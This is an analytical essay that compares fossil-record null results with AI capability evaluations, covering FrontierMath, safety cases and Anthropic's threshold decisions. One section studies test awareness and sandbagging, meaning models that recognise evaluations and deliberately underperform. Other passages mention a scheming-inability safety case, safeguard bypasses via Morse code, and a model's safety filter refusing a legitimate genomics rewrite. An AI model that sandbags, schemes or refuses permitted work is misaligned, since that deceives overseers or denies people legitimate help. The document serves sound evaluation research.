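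Family trees reveal more ghost lineages. When one line splits into two, both branches start at the same time, so a fossil from one branch shows that the other already existed. *The smallest known Devonian tetrapod shows unexpectedly derived features* applies this to a 44.8-millimetre lower jaw that an expedition collected in Greenland in 1987. The study's family tree places the animal, *Brittagnathus*, next to *Pederpes*. The line leading to *Whatcheeria*, a related animal from Carboniferous rocks in Iowa, branches off slightly earlier. If the tree is right, the *Whatcheeria* line had separated before the Devonian ended and must have survived the extinction.

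The tree may not be right. The analysis found 72 equally good versions of it, and a test of how firmly the data support each branch could not resolve the part around *Brittagnathus*. Different trees imply different ghost lineages, and *Can We Reliably Calibrate Deep Nodes in the Tetrapod Tree?* shows that this substantially changes the timeline of tetrapod origins. Genetic comparisons of living animals don't settle the timeline either. *Earliest amniote tracks recalibrate the timeline of tetrapod evolution* lists 32 published dates for the split between the amphibian and amniote lines, ranging from 333 to 395 million years ago.

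Descent therefore guaranteed only that some tetrapods survived, not how many, of what kinds, or whether they walked on land.

Capabilities don't come with even this limited guarantee. If a 2026 model can do something that a 2023 model couldn't, a 2025 model may or may not have been able to do it. Even if the 2023 and 2026 models can both do it, the 2025 model might not have been able to, since newer models do worse than their predecessors on some tasks.

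The fossil case is a misleading guide in one respect. Everyone was already certain that some tetrapods had survived the Tournaisian, so no number of empty beds could have shown that they had died out then. An AI model, however, may completely lack the capability being tested, in which case a null result is correct. This possibility doesn't change the likelihood ratio of a given test, but the tester starts from lower odds than Romer did, and so has less reason to assume that the missing thing is there.

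### What trends can replace

Testers do have a starting estimate, because AI models tend to improve fairly regularly. Suppose the trend across a developer's earlier models gives a new one a 90 percent chance of having some ability. Using the earlier likelihood ratio of 0.6, ten failures on a small token budget would lower that only to 84 percent. If the trend had suggested a 20 percent chance, the same failures would lower it to 13 percent. When the test is this weak, the tester's conclusion depends mostly on the trend.

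A particular skill can depart from the general trend. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down Epoch AI's general capability index by subject. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the highest overall score, 166, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone the order reverses, with Astra at 164 and Fable at 167. Anyone who used the overall ranking to guess which model was better at programming would have been wrong, though the difference was small.

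The error was larger in a test by First Proof (2026), a project that gives AI systems unpublished research problems in mathematics. In May 2026, Epoch AI had measured a lag of roughly four months between open-weight and closed models on general benchmarks. In October, First Proof gave ten problems to a system built on Kimi K3, an open-weight model released that summer, and every answer the system submitted contained major errors. Reviewers judged the system generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025, so it was about ten months behind.

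Here the null result was more accurate than the trend. It also met the standard of a positive control, since the other systems between them solved all ten problems, so none was impossible. Expert mathematicians did the marking. The Kimi system cost about $2,000 to run, slightly more than the system that solved the most problems, so a small budget doesn't explain its failure.

Trends also share a weakness with genetic dates, since both can depend on the evidence they are used to check. *Earliest amniote tracks* notes that the genetic dates agreed well with the known fossils partly because researchers had used known fossils to calibrate them, so the agreement was not fully independent support. An AI trend is made of test scores, so if every test in the series drew out too little of the models' ability, the trend is too low as well. A new null result that falls on the trend line then confirms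 nothing.

Researchers can also trust a trend too much. *Can We Reliably Calibrate Deep Nodes* argues that some methods of dating family trees in effect use an assumed rate of change to override fossils that don't fit it. A tester who dismissed the Kimi result because an open-weight model "should" have been only four months behind would have made the same mistake.

The closest AI equivalent to descent is training an existing model further. If a few worked examples bring out an ability, the original model probably had most of it already, because a few examples can't teach very much. Researchers restored the hidden skills in the password-locked models this way. The original may have had little of the ability if it only appears after months of training on thousands of problems. A modified model's success can therefore be evidence about the original's abilities, but the evidence is weaker the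 more training came in between.

### Discovery and acquisition

No new tetrapod can be added to the Tournaisian, so if palaeontologists said an animal was missing from those rocks and somebody later found it there, the palaeontologists were wrong from the start. A claim that AI can't do something, however, may be true when it is made and false a year later. If a later test finds the ability, the model may have had it all along, or developers may have added it since the claim was made.

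FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, shows how large such a change can be. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), reports that the mathematicians who wrote the problems, mostly professors and postdoctoral researchers, each spent some weeks on a small research project and turned the result into a question that a computer could mark. Epoch AI, which runs the test, once suggested that some of these problems might resist AI for decades. The best model scored about 5 percent in July 2025 and 97.6 percent in September 2026. By then, AI had solved every problem at least once.

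The intermediate scores come from three Epoch AI reports: *FrontierMath Tier 4* for GPT-5 Pro, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* for GPT-5.2 Pro, and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* for GPT-5.4 Pro.

| Model | Tier 4 score | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, July 2025 | About 5% | Original |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | Original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
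| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | Corrected |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.2% | Corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 97.6% | Corrected |

Only some of the rise in this table came from better testing revealing what AI could already do, so the table is not simply a larger version of Romer's gap. According to the change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the organisation raised the token budget tenfold in November 2025 because models kept running out. In January 2026 it found a fault in how its program marked one problem and a fault in the wording of another. Fixing both gave GPT-5.2 Pro credit for two more problems, worth about four percentage points.

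A larger correction followed in June. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that an audit found errors in 42 percent of the problems across all FrontierMath tiers. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven. All the scores rose and the ranking of the models barely changed, as we would expect if the models had stayed the same and the test had improved.

None of this comes close to explaining the whole rise. If all 19 faulty problems were impossible to get right, and the best model of July 2025 would otherwise have solved them as often as the rest, it should have scored about 8 percent instead of 5. The tenfold larger token budget in McFadyen and colleagues' study added 11.7 points on FrontierMath, and a second run gave GPT-5 Pro another four points. Those gains came from later models and can't properly be added together, but even adding both to the 8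 percent would bring the July 2025 model to only about 24 percent.

Leaked answers don't explain the rise to 31 percent either. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems, while Epoch AI withheld the other 20. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 50 percent of the withheld problems but only 18 percent of the ones OpenAI had access to.

Most of the rise was therefore acquisition. The low scores of July 2025 were roughly right about the models of July 2025, and the mistake was to treat them as a forecast. To separate the two routes properly, a tester would rerun an old model on the corrected problems with the current budget. Any improvement in the old model's score would be discovery, and the remaining difference between it and a new model would be acquisition. Testers rarely have such comparisons for famous results. Adamczewski and Bloom note in *FrontierMath Erdős* that nobody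 has systematically compared different models on the open problems that AI has recently solved, so we don't know when models first became able to solve them.

New tools are harder to classify. Better software around an old model may let it break into a network it couldn't enter before, even though the model's weights haven't changed. We can reasonably call this a discovery if the software already existed at the time of the test, or if a competent attacker could have written it then, because the tester could have used it too. If the software depends on an idea that nobody had until later, the original null result was sound when the tester reported it but is now out of date.

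AI can gain new capabilities after a test, so a null result about AI is a weaker guide to the future than one about fossils. It is no weaker as a statement about one unchanged model on the date of the test. When somebody finds a fossil in a supposedly empty bed, we know that the earlier search missed it, but when a new model passes a test that older models failed, we learn little about whether the earlier test was any good. A list of overturned claims about AI will therefore make capability tests look worse than they were.

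### When a model can recognise a test

A fossil doesn't change when someone looks for it, but a language model can respond to signs that its task is a test. While working on a task, some recent models output remarks that it looks artificial or is probably an evaluation. Researchers call this test awareness.

A model that recognises a capability test may perform as well as it otherwise would, or better. The result is misleading only if recognising the test makes the model do worse. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. To hide an ability completely, a model would have to recognise the test and underperform on every attempt, because a single success would reveal the ability.

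Suppose a test would detect an ability in 90 percent of the models that have it, if they try. A null result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1. Now suppose that one capable model in five would recognise the test and hold back every time. The detection probability falls to 72 percent and the likelihood ratio rises to 0.28. A tester who was initially 50 percent confident that the model had the ability should end at about 22 percent instead of 9. More attempts would help a little, but the ratio can never fall below 0.2, the same limit that a faulty setup imposes, because the models that hold back will fail however often the tester runs them.

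The usual controls can reveal a faulty setup, but they don't reveal a model that holds back only on dangerous tasks, because it will still do well on a harmless control task. A second model that has the dangerous ability is not a much better control, since it may respond to tests differently from the first.

An ordinary failure is still evidence that a model lacks an ability, even if the model may know it is being tested. Treating that failure as a sign of hidden ability would repeat Earl Warren's mistake, which test awareness makes especially tempting. But simple inability is a poor explanation when a model fails an easy task after completing harder ones of the same kind, or does worse whenever a task looks more like a test.

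Test awareness therefore makes a null result about AI weaker than one about fossils, but it is hard to say by how much. The rate at which models mention being tested is a poor measure, because a model may mention the test and carry on as usual, or recognise it without saying so. The tester needs to know how often recognising a test lowers the score of a model that has the ability. For natural abilities, nobody can observe that directly until the ability has been found in some other way.

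### Searching the same model again

AI testers have much better access to what they study than fossil hunters do. A rockfall or a tide can destroy a fossil bed, but as long as somebody keeps a model's file, a tester can run the model again with more tokens, a different prompt or new tools while leaving everything else the same. When Epoch AI increased its token budget, it reran a selection of recent models. First Proof finished all its testing in four days, whereas Smithson's search took years.

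Repeated runs can also show how much each run misses. GPT-5 Pro solved six Tier 4 problems in one run through OpenAI's web application and six in another through Epoch AI's own software. Together the two runs solved eight different problems, so each run missed two of the six that the other solved.

Ecologists use overlaps like this to estimate how many animals live in an area. They multiply the two counts and divide by the number of animals seen both times. Here that gives 6 × 6 / 4, or nine problems within the model's reach, which would mean the two runs together missed only one. The true number is probably higher, because the method assumes that the model is equally likely to solve every problem within its reach, and problems it solves only rarely would usually be missing from both runs. The two runs also used different software. Even so, this is better information than most fossil collectors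 have had about what they were missing, but it is available only when the model solves at least some problems.

Testers can also find out why an attempt failed. Epoch AI reports that when it tested xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, network errors and timeouts affected eight of the 48 Tier 4 problems. The program generally marked those as wrong, and the model's final score was 2 percent. Up to a sixth of the test therefore didn't measure Grok 4's mathematical ability, and readers know this because Epoch AI kept a record of the errors. A fossil collector who finds nothing in a stretch of cliff usually can't tell whether the animals were never there, rotted away or lay a few centimetres further in.

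A developer can also examine a model's internal activity while it works. This could show that the model represents the solution to a problem but then fails to give it, or that it has recognised a test without mentioning it. Footprints sometimes give palaeontologists similar evidence of animals missing from a site's bones. *Earliest amniote tracks* notes that the tracks at Blue Beach include those of temnospondyls, an extinct group of amphibian relatives, although none of the bones from the site belong to that group. But an inspection that finds nothing inside a model is another null result, and it has its own detection probability.

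Access to the model makes a thorough null result much easier to obtain in AI testing than in fossil hunting, and a tester who uses that access properly can report a stronger null result than any palaeontologist could about the Tournaisian. Access doesn't strengthen a null result from someone who ran one short test and stopped. It is also unequal, since outside testers often depend on the developer for early use of a model and for any view of its internals, and they can't retest an old model once the company withdraws it.

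### Ability at a price

A larger budget improves a fossil collector's chance of finding a tetrapod from the Tournaisian, but it doesn't affect whether any lived then. A model's capabilities, however, depend partly on how much people are willing to spend on it.

In First Proof's October test, GPT-6 Astra working alone answered seven of the ten problems correctly for $36. ProofCouncil, a scaffold built on Astra, answered nine for $1,888. A two-problem difference could easily be luck, but the previous round had the same difference. If the difference is real, whether Astra can solve the extra two problems depends on the software and the budget. It can with the right software and about $1,900 of computing, but probably not with one query and $36.

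Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models a budget of $300 per problem, so their results show what the models could do at that price. The 68 mathematical problems came from a collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, and all were still open in August 2026. The models had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Astra solved two problems, or 3 percent, and the other four models solved none.

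AI had already solved several open problems in mathematics by then, so it would be badly misleading to read those four zeros as showing that it can't. For example, Claude Fable 5 had discovered a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, which the mathematician Levent Alpöge had presented. Adamczewski and Bloom note that such announcements often leave out the number of attempts, the cost and the amount of help from mathematicians, so they can't be compared with a result at $300 per problem. The 68 problems may also be harder than average, because they were the ones left after AI had solved some of the others.

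A capability is therefore better described by a curve showing how the chance of success changes with effort than by a yes or no. A test measures one point on that curve. A model that fails thoroughly on a $300 budget will very probably fail on $30 too, but the result is much weaker evidence about how it would do on $30,000. Effort includes skill as well as money. An expert who notices and corrects a model's mistakes may get results that the model would never reach alone, and a test that allows no human help can't measure that difference.

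An AI tester can make a null result strong by keeping the claim narrow. A careful test can support "no success at $300 per problem with this software" very well, because the search covers almost everything that the claim covers. A palaeontologist in 2000 had no equivalent, because nobody wanted to make a claim about the Tournaisian that covered only the tetrapods one man could find at weekends. The null result becomes weak when somebody drops the conditions and reports only that the model can't do the task.

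The conditions also go out of date. Between First Proof's second and third rounds, the cost of testing OpenAI's model alone fell from $117 to $36, while the number of correct answers rose by two. The problems were different, so this isn't an exact comparison, but a null result stated in dollars clearly doesn't hold for long. If a model's weights are public, the result can go out of date even if the model never changes, because computing gets cheaper and other people write better tools for it.

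### How new abilities first appear

One row of the table is still unsettled. Early members of an animal group are hard to find and recognise, and abilities may begin in a similar way. If they do, a null result is least reliable when an ability is new.

Tier 4 fits this pattern. The ability first appeared on a few problems, unreliably, and in a form that a mathematician might not have accepted as genuine. When the test came out, the models had solved only three problems between them across all runs. According to 量子位, even those solutions relied on correct assumptions that the models had not properly justified. GPT-5 Pro later solved some problems in one run and failed them in the next. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that AI had previously found numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own.

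Whether a tester saw the first signs depended on the marking. Tier 4 checks only the final answer, so it gave credit for a lucky assumption or a shortcut. A test that required a full proof would probably have recorded zero and missed them. First Proof's reviewers also judged how well each system explained its work and cited earlier research. They found adequate citations in only four of Astra's ten solutions, so a strict marker could have failed some of the correct ones.

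This evidence comes only from mathematics, which is unusual in that a computer can check the final answer to a very hard question. A dangerous ability might appear in the same patchy way, or more suddenly if it needs many steps that all have to work. To find out, testers would have to run several generations of models under the same conditions on the same large set of related tasks, from easy to very hard.

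## What a null result can be allowed to decide

Developers can't wait for that research before they decide whether to release a model, so they have to act on the null results they have. Two people can agree on how strong a null result is and still disagree about the release, because they expect different losses if the result is wrong.

### What a wrong answer costs

Suppose that perfectly effective safeguards for a model cost 20 units, and that releasing the model without them causes 1,000 units of harm if it has some dangerous capability and none if it doesn't. The safeguards are then worth adding if the chance that the model has the capability is above 2 percent. At 5 percent, the expected harm from releasing it without safeguards is 50 units, but at 1 percent it is only 10 units, which is less than the safeguards cost.

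A null result can change this decision only if it lowers the developer's estimate below the 2 percent threshold. Suppose the developer starts with an estimate of 5 percent. If a test would detect the capability in 81 percent of the models that have it, a null result lowers the estimate to 1 percent, and the developer can skip the safeguards. If the test would detect it in only 40 percent of them, a null result is still evidence, but it lowers the estimate only to about 3 percent, so the developer should buy the safeguards anyway. They should also buy them if the weaker test does find the capability, so the weaker test isn't worth paying for when making this decision.

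A better test can be worth a lot. Without any test, this developer spends 20 units on safeguards. With a test that detects 90 percent of capable models, it has a 4.5 percent chance of finding the capability and needing the safeguards. Otherwise it can release the model without them, with a remaining risk of about 0.5 percent. The average cost falls to about 6 units, so the test is worth up to 14.

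The table shows how good a test must be before its null result justifies skipping the 20-unit safeguards.

| Chance of the capability before the test | Detection probability needed if an unguarded release would cost 1,000 | If it would cost 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 61% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 82% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 92% | 99.92% |
| 50% | 98% | 99.98% |

Testers could reach some of the figures in the middle column. If a method recovers the hidden skill in all seven of seven password-locked models, the 95 percent lower bound on its detection probability is about 65 percent, which is enough for the first row. To support 99.6 percent in the same way, the method would have to succeed on all of about 790 locked models. Even then, natural abilities may be harder to find than planted ones.

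Palaeontologists never had to meet standards like these. When some of them wrongly read Romer's gap as a real absence, the result was a few textbooks to revise and perhaps some collecting trips that nobody made. Most of the bones were still in the rock when somebody looked. But a developer who publishes a model's weights after tests miss a dangerous capability can't take them back.

Safeguards can also block legitimate work. Patro (2026), in *Fable is not a useful model*, describes asking Anthropic's Claude Fable to help rewrite a widely used genomics program in another programming language. The model's safety filter immediately rejected the request and offered to pass it to an older model. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic later cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 percent to reduce such false alarms, while still barring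 work in areas like virology and toxicology.

The *Singapore Consensus* calls the choice between these errors a dilemma. Early safeguards may prove unnecessary or ineffective, but waiting for clear evidence of a risk may leave society unprepared or too late to act. Better measurement would reduce the need for large safety margins.

### The inability argument and its premises

An inability argument concludes that a model is safe to release because it lacks the ability to cause the harm in question. It often forms part of a safety case, which *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines as a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. Aerospace, nuclear and car engineers used safety cases long before leading AI developers wrote them into their policies (Feakins, *Clear, Compelling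 Arguments*, 2026).

Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave an early account of what such an argument assumes. Their paper, *Declare and Justify* (2024), lists three assumptions behind tests of an existing model and seven more behind forecasts about future models. The main assumptions can be grouped into four premises.

1. The developer has specified the ways in which the model could cause the harm.
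2. The tests cover those ways, so a model that fails the tests can't cause the harm.
3. The testers drew out at least as much ability as a misuser could.
4. The result will hold until the next test.

If all four are true, the model is safe to release until the next test.

**The threat is specified.** Testers can't check a route to harm that they haven't thought of. Barnett and Thiergart think a developer might be able to defend this premise for misuse, if its experts can find every route an attacker could. That is hard to establish when the attacker may be a well-funded state. Barnett and Thiergart see much less hope of defending the premise for risks from an AI system acting on its own, because the system may notice routes that people don't.

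An outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case shows how a specification can be too narrow. The company had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals of its own. One premise was that people working under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, so a model would need exceptional skill at avoiding notice. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) challenged this premise with two accidents. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a bad software deployment cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. Because neither was deliberate, they don't show that a model could carry out sabotage, but they do show that one change can pass ordinary checks and cause enormous damage even if no one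 has any special skill at hiding it.

**The tests must cover the threat.** Failing a test rules out the real task only if any model that could do the real task could also pass the test. A model that fails a test of finding unknown software flaws, for example, might still break into a company's network by persuading an employee to reveal a password.

Barrett and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's results gave moderate support to the claim that the model did poorly on the company's own tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in actual use. These ratings are judgements, and readers can't use them to calculate how much to change their beliefs, because the reviewers considered publishing likelihood ratios but decided the numbers would be too subjective.

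**Elicitation should match what a misuser could do.** *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test that fell short of this. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5 percent of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error, in the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. With a new scaffold from the Naptime project, the same model exploited 71 percent in one attempt and all of them when allowed several.

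They conclude that tests can set a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper one. They also concede that to assess misuse, testers only need to get more out of the model than attackers can, even if they don't find its limit. A developer can give its testers a version without safety training and let them train it further, while the public gets only monitored access. The testers' advantage largely disappears if the developer publishes the weights or somebody steals them.

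Barrett and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro relies on a null result holding until the next regular test. The company assumes that if a model stays below an alert threshold, the models it develops before that test will stay below the dangerous level. But it is also working to add some of the abilities that it argues its models lack, because they make its products more useful. Barnett and Thiergart add that nobody can reliably predict how long after a lesser ability the dangerous one will appear, and that the two may appear together. A business that builds on another company's model has a further problem, as Lee and colleagues note, because the supplier may update the model without telling it.

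These doubts add up, but they don't necessarily defeat the argument. Suppose that each of the first three premises has an independent 90 percent chance of being true, and that the tests would detect every capable model if all three are true and none otherwise. The tests then have about a 73 percent chance of detecting a capable model. A null result lowers a 5 percent chance of the capability to 1.4 percent, and a 10 percent chance to 2.9 percent. With harm of 1,000 units, a developer who started at 5 percent could skip the safeguards, while one who started at 10 percent should adopt them.

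The fourth premise could change the first developer's decision. If there is also a 1 percent chance that better tools will give the model the capability before the next test, the total risk is about 2.4 percent, and the safeguards are worth adopting.

### Whether a null result can justify release

Some researchers think a null result can't establish that a system is safe, at least for now. Barnett and Thiergart think that when testers can't justify the assumptions behind an evaluation, they should still run it, but nobody should use the results to argue that the system is safe. They propose that regulators halt development if a developer can't justify its assumptions. Barrett and colleagues argue that behavioural tests alone can't give the assurance that a decision with such high stakes requires.

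The *Singapore Consensus* says that testers generally can't yet establish that a system lacks a particular harmful ability or tendency. In its example, researchers discovered only after a system's release that it answered dangerous requests sent in Morse code. This is better evidence that testers can miss a flaw in safeguards than that they can miss an ability, since the developer could already have known that the model had the information.

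By August 2026, researchers had reworked the Google DeepMind safety case to rely mainly on safeguards and control of the model. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists the remaining doubts about the new version, including the possibility that tools, memory and accumulated context would give the model abilities it lacked when tested. Many of these doubts would defeat an argument based on inability alone, and according to the paper there is a strong case for removing the inability argument altogether.

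There is also a good argument for letting a failed test count towards release. If it can never count, a developer has no way to show that any model lacks a dangerous ability, even one far weaker than models people have used for years. Ignoring failures also conflicts with probability theory, because if a success would raise our estimate of the danger, a failure must lower it. Kaur, and separately Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, calculated how many clean trials a given claim needs, and for some claims the number is feasible. Barnett and Thiergart's concession about misuse also supports this argument, although they say that current evaluations don't meet the conditions.

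Null results are also a problem for developers who rely on safeguards. Developers learn whether safeguards work largely by having people try to get past them, and each failed attempt is a null result with its own detection probability. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that outside testers, some working for rewards, found a small number of potentially effective ways around the company's new filters. Anthropic found remedies for these but still had to judge how many others the testers had missed.

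Safeguards help because they can fail for different reasons than a capability test. If there is a 5 percent chance that the model has the ability despite a null result, and an independent 10 percent chance that the safeguards would fail, the chance of both is 0.5 percent. A developer who relies on both therefore doesn't need either one to be as reliable as it would have to be alone.

How much a null result can justify therefore depends on the severity of the harm and the starting estimate. If the harm is moderate and the model probably lacks the ability, a well-powered test with good controls can reasonably settle the matter. For a catastrophe, the test would need the detection probabilities in the last column of the table, which are so high that the sceptics are right in practice. Their case is also stronger for AI systems acting on their own, because testers then have no human attacker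 to outdo and the model may recognise the test.

### When Anthropic could not rule out a threshold

A developer can also decide in advance who bears the burden of proof. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes a policy under which the company must add stronger protections when a model reaches a capability threshold or when the company hasn't yet determined that the model is far enough below it. An inconclusive test therefore leads to more protection.

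Anthropic applied this approach to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The threshold concerned models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic, Opus 4 clearly did better than the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on some related tasks, and some outside testers said it behaved differently from anything they had tested. The company had not established that Opus 4 crossed the threshold, but it "could not rule out the need" for stronger protections and released the model with them. It said it might remove them if further testing showed they were unnecessary.

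The decision was easier because Anthropic had already planned to introduce the protections early. It wanted them ready before a model needed them, and it expected to improve them through use. As in the earlier example, this practice made the protections worth more to the company than the immediate risk alone would suggest.

Anthropic still relied on null results for other decisions. It had released 3.7 Sonnet under its ordinary protections because it judged the model far enough below the threshold. It also decided that Opus 4 did not need the next, stricter level. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that the company had ruled out that level without publicly defining it, although its first policy had promised a definition by then. A spokesperson replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the old system. The revision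 may explain the missing definition, but outsiders still couldn't check how far below the threshold Opus 4 was.

### The judgement on Claude Mythos 5.2

In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its second threshold for chemical and biological weapons. This threshold is much higher than the one that concerned the company in 2025. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the previous model, describes it as the point at which AI could replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team needs for a novel weapon. Anthropic already treated several of its models as able to give people significant help with known weapons.

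The tests behind this null result still found signs that the model was useful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's account of two exercises in which teams worked with the model on difficult scientific scenarios. In one exercise, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it, as did 14 of 16 in the other. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the work without the model, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged how new or important an idea was.

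Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, agreed that the model probably hadn't crossed the biology threshold, but disputed Anthropic's decision on a separate threshold for autonomy in the same article. Mowshowitz also complained that Anthropic had not made clear what biology score would have counted as crossing. Without that, readers can see that the scores went up but can't tell how close they were to the threshold.

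Mowshowitz also expects somebody to eventually find a way around the weaknesses that hold these models back, and was "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance". The jump from 5 to 71 percent with the Naptime scaffold shows that this can happen, at least in cybersecurity. If only poor judgement keeps a model below a threshold, a technique that corrects its judgement could push it over without new training. The teams also reported problems with the software around the model, which may have caused some of the shortfall.

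The review of Mythos 5.1 agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about that model too, but found the evidence thin. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the main exercises, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. In one automated test the model could use a million tokens, and the review estimates that the people it was compared with had two to ten times the resources. Models in AISI's cybersecurity tests solved some tasks only with more than 10 million tokens, so it is reasonable to worry that the limit held Mythos 5.1 back, though nobody knows whether more tokens would help as much on this biology task. The review also objected that Anthropic reported no outside check of its chemical and biological findings.

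Existing safeguards reduce the harm a mistake here could do. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. The public gets Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic therefore used the null result to decide whether it needed to do more, which is a smaller decision than whether to release the model to everyone without safeguards.

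### What the European code requires

European rules now address several of the same weaknesses. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out how developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models should test for serious risks. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the code is voluntary because developers may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and enforcement of the underlying rules starts in August 2026.

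The code's elicitation requirements nearly make the third premise of the inability argument policy. Developers who sign the code must use methods that are at least state of the art, and match the elicitation skills of the relevant misusers and the tools the model will have in ordinary use. They must give testers enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and enough engineering support to find software faults and refusals that would lower the results. The code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. Where appropriate, testers should also have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

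The code also generally requires independent outside evaluators. A developer that searches early and still can't find qualified ones may go ahead, but must account for the extra uncertainty. The code mentions using large enough samples and measuring statistical power as ways to show that a test is sound, but its definition gives no figure for how much power is enough.

One provision of the code reduces a developer's duties after a certain kind of null result. If a new model scores no higher than a "safe reference model" on suitable quick benchmarks, and the developer knows of no difference or new scenario that would materially raise the risk, the developer can treat the new model as similarly safe and doesn't need an outside evaluation. This is sensible for a slightly altered version of a well-understood model. But if testers missed an ability in the reference model, they may miss it in every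 model they compare with it. The code partly addresses this by requiring a wide enough safety margin. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or carry out the full assessment.

Published reports can show how closely companies follow these requirements. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight companies disclosed with the code's elicitation clause. It records details such as flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and results over five attempts in some weapons-related tests. Because it covers only disclosures, a missing detail may mean that the test was poor or just that the report was short.

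### What a report of a null result should state

A reader who has to act on a null result needs to know which decision the developer used it for and what result would have changed that decision. Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used its safety case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research. The safety case also didn't define "severe harm", so they had to supply their own definition. Barnett and Thiergart recommend that developers publish their assumptions, justify each one, and have outside experts review them.

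The report should then give five details about the search. The table uses an invented cybersecurity test, with costs based on AISI's average of about $10 for a run of up to 50 million tokens.

| Detail | Too vague to use | Specific enough to use |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | "We tested the model extensively" | Three specialists worked for 20 days with a version that doesn't refuse, and trained it on 200 practice exercises |
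| Budget | "The model had ample resources" | 300 attempts of up to 50 million tokens each, for about $3,000, with success rates on easier tasks at four smaller budgets |
| Controls | "We validated the setup" | The same method recovered a hidden skill in 20 of 20 password-locked models |
| Detectable effect size | "The model can't do this" | No successes, so the 95 percent upper bound is about 1 percent per attempt with this setup |
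| Expiry date | None | Three months, or sooner if the model or its tools change |

When testers describe their effort, they should state whose effort they were trying to match. Twenty days of specialist work may exceed what a lone criminal could do but fall far short of a state's resources. Results at several budgets show whether the model was still improving at the largest one, which is why the review of Mythos 5.1 asked for them. A developer with no positive control should say so in the report, since readers might otherwise assume the test could have found the ability.

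The detectable effect size is the smallest success rate, or the smallest benefit to a user, that the test would probably have detected. Hong and colleagues reported it unusually clearly for their laboratory trial, so readers could see that "no significant difference" did not rule out a substantial benefit.

Some details could help an attacker, which is why Anthropic withheld the specific weapons scenarios behind its 2025 decision. Barrett and colleagues suggest that a developer in this position should say that further evidence exists, explain its part in the argument and, where possible, let trusted outside reviewers see it. A developer can usually publish the number of attempts, the budget and the expiry date without revealing the scenario.

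Null results need short expiry dates. The *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 is dated September 1, and Anthropic announced Mythos 5.2 ten weeks later, on November 9. The new model needed its own tests, however recent the old ones were. Meanwhile, the price of a million tokens of output fell from $50 to $40, so a misuser with a fixed budget could buy a quarter more. A report should therefore name events that end its validity early, such as further training or a new scaffold that sharply improves the model's results on related tasks.
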